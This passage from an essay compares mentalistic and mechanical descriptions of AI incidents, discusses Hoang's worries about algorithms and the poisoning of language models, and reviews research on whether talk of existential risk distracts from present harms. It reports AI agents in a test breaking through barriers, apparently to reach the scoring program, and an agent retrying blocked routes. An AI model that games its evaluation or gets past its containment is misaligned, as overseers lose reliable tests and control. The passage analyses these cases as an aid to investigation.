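| Likely remedy | Train the agents differently and watch for signs of planning | Rebuild the barriers, close the board and cut outside connections |
| Who must act | Researchers who train and study the models | Managers and engineers who run the tests, and companies that protect possible targets |
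| What readers may miss | OpenAI's decisions, and other explanations of the same behaviour | Repeated attempts after failure, and programs building on one another's results |

The main risk of the first description is that people will invent a motive. Anyone who heard that agents had broken into a company during a test would probably guess that they wanted to cheat by taking the answers, which METR thinks was mostly wrong. An engineer who made that guess might lock away the answers but leave the scoring program where it was.

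But METR's correction also uses the language of motives, and it is useful because it leads to a prediction that engineers can check. If the agents' activity was directed at the scoring program, similar agents are likely to look for information about scoring in other tests, including tests with no answers to steal. Dennett defended talk of beliefs and desires because it helps people make predictions of this sort.

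Investigators still need to be careful about their evidence for a motive, because a language model's written explanation may not describe the steps it took, as the research on addition showed. What agents do when conditions change is safer evidence. If they stop searching once they have the scoring rules, that supports METR's explanation, and if they keep looking for answers, that counts against it.

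About 500 agents did not join the attack. This is hard to explain by what "the agents" wanted, or by training alone if they all had the same training. Perhaps some never received the relevant messages or had already finished their work. Neither vocabulary provides the answer, though either could prompt an investigator to look for it.

A purely mechanical account has a different fault. An engineer who hears that a barrier failed may repair it and consider the matter closed. But programs of this kind may try another way when one is blocked, as the agent in the Medicare portal did, and these particular programs could also pass on what they had found. Engineers who know this will expect the next agents to find other weaknesses, and will test several barriers together.

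As with the Medicare breach, a longer description can give this warning without mental words. An investigator could write that OpenAI ran about 1,200 programs behind inadequate barriers, and that many of them kept producing new attempts and sharing the results until some got through.

The table lists what each wording suggests, but professional investigators may not be so easily influenced. In Hou's experiment, readers hardly changed their opinions when plain words replaced mental ones. Nobody seems to have tried the same experiment with engineers who investigate accidents.

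### Hoang's dangerous algorithms

Lê Nguyên Hoang shows that someone can take part in the French discussion and be very worried about the safety of algorithms. He is a mathematician who works on cybersecurity and runs Tournesol, the video recommendation project that Alombert admires. In May 2024 he and Alombert spoke in the same session of a conference she helped organize. The conference programme, Université Paris 8's *Critique de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), uses her vocabulary of automata and says that AI systems neither learn nor invent. Hoang also contributed a chapter to the collection that Alombert and colleagues published in 2025.

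He is most concerned about the algorithms that decide what people see on social networks. In his conference abstract, he calls it urgent to put them under democratic control, but he also raises difficulties with doing so. He asks how far freedom of expression includes a right to the means of reaching a large audience. He adds that experts may deserve extra weight on some subjects, and that the people who volunteer to judge content may not resemble the population. If most of Tournesol's contributors were science students, for example, its recommendations would reflect their tastes more than the public's.

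A recommendation algorithm can be dangerous without being anything like a mind. It chooses videos for a very large number of people, so a slight bias toward outrage can affect public debate even if the program understands nothing about politics. The danger comes from its scale and position, which a test of intelligence would not measure.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), which Hoang co-wrote, extends his concerns to language models. It argues that developers cannot expect a model to be both highly accurate and secure if they train it on huge collections of material from users, some of whom are malicious or fake. To be accurate, a model has to absorb a great deal of detail from such data, which gives attackers an opportunity to influence it and may expose private information. The paper's case that these models are unsafe is statistical and treats them entirely as calculations.

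He also describes algorithms in human terms. The title of the book he wrote with Jean-Lou Fourquet, *La Dictature des algorithmes* ("The Dictatorship of Algorithms"), casts them as dictators. Alombert still cites the book to support her warning about fake accounts.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out the present?

Even if the 2023 letter's warning makes sense without the word "minds", one reason to object to the letter remains. People may have only so much attention, and stories about machines that replace humanity may leave less of it for workers, artists and lonely teenagers.

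In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

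This is good evidence against the idea that one fear displaces another in readers' minds. But reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, also notes that the result does not show what happens in institutions, where people decide on funding, expertise and regulation.

Alombert and her allies could reasonably say that they would expect the distraction to occur in institutions. If a regulator with twenty inspectors sends eight to audit the most powerful models, only twelve are left to examine programs that reject loan applications. Public opinion could stay the same, because people can worry about both risks at once. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow grants, staff and legislation over several years, instead of asking people how they feel after reading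 a headline.

They would also have to work out what caused any change they found. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step of the distraction argument. In one version, talk of existential risk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which draws attention away from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, which made more people worry about existential risk. It does accept that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms. That is closer to Alombert's complaint, and it concerns companies' efforts to avoid regulation more than anyone's belief in digital minds.

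The competition for resources may also be less severe than the example of the inspectors suggests. An outside audit can look for both biased loan decisions and dangerous abilities, and a duty to report accidents applies to both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make larger disasters more likely. For example, if disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what is happening, a government will find it harder to organize a response to a pandemic or a war. The 2023 letter cites this paper in its first footnote, so at least some of the signatories had reason to care about Alombert's list as well as their own.
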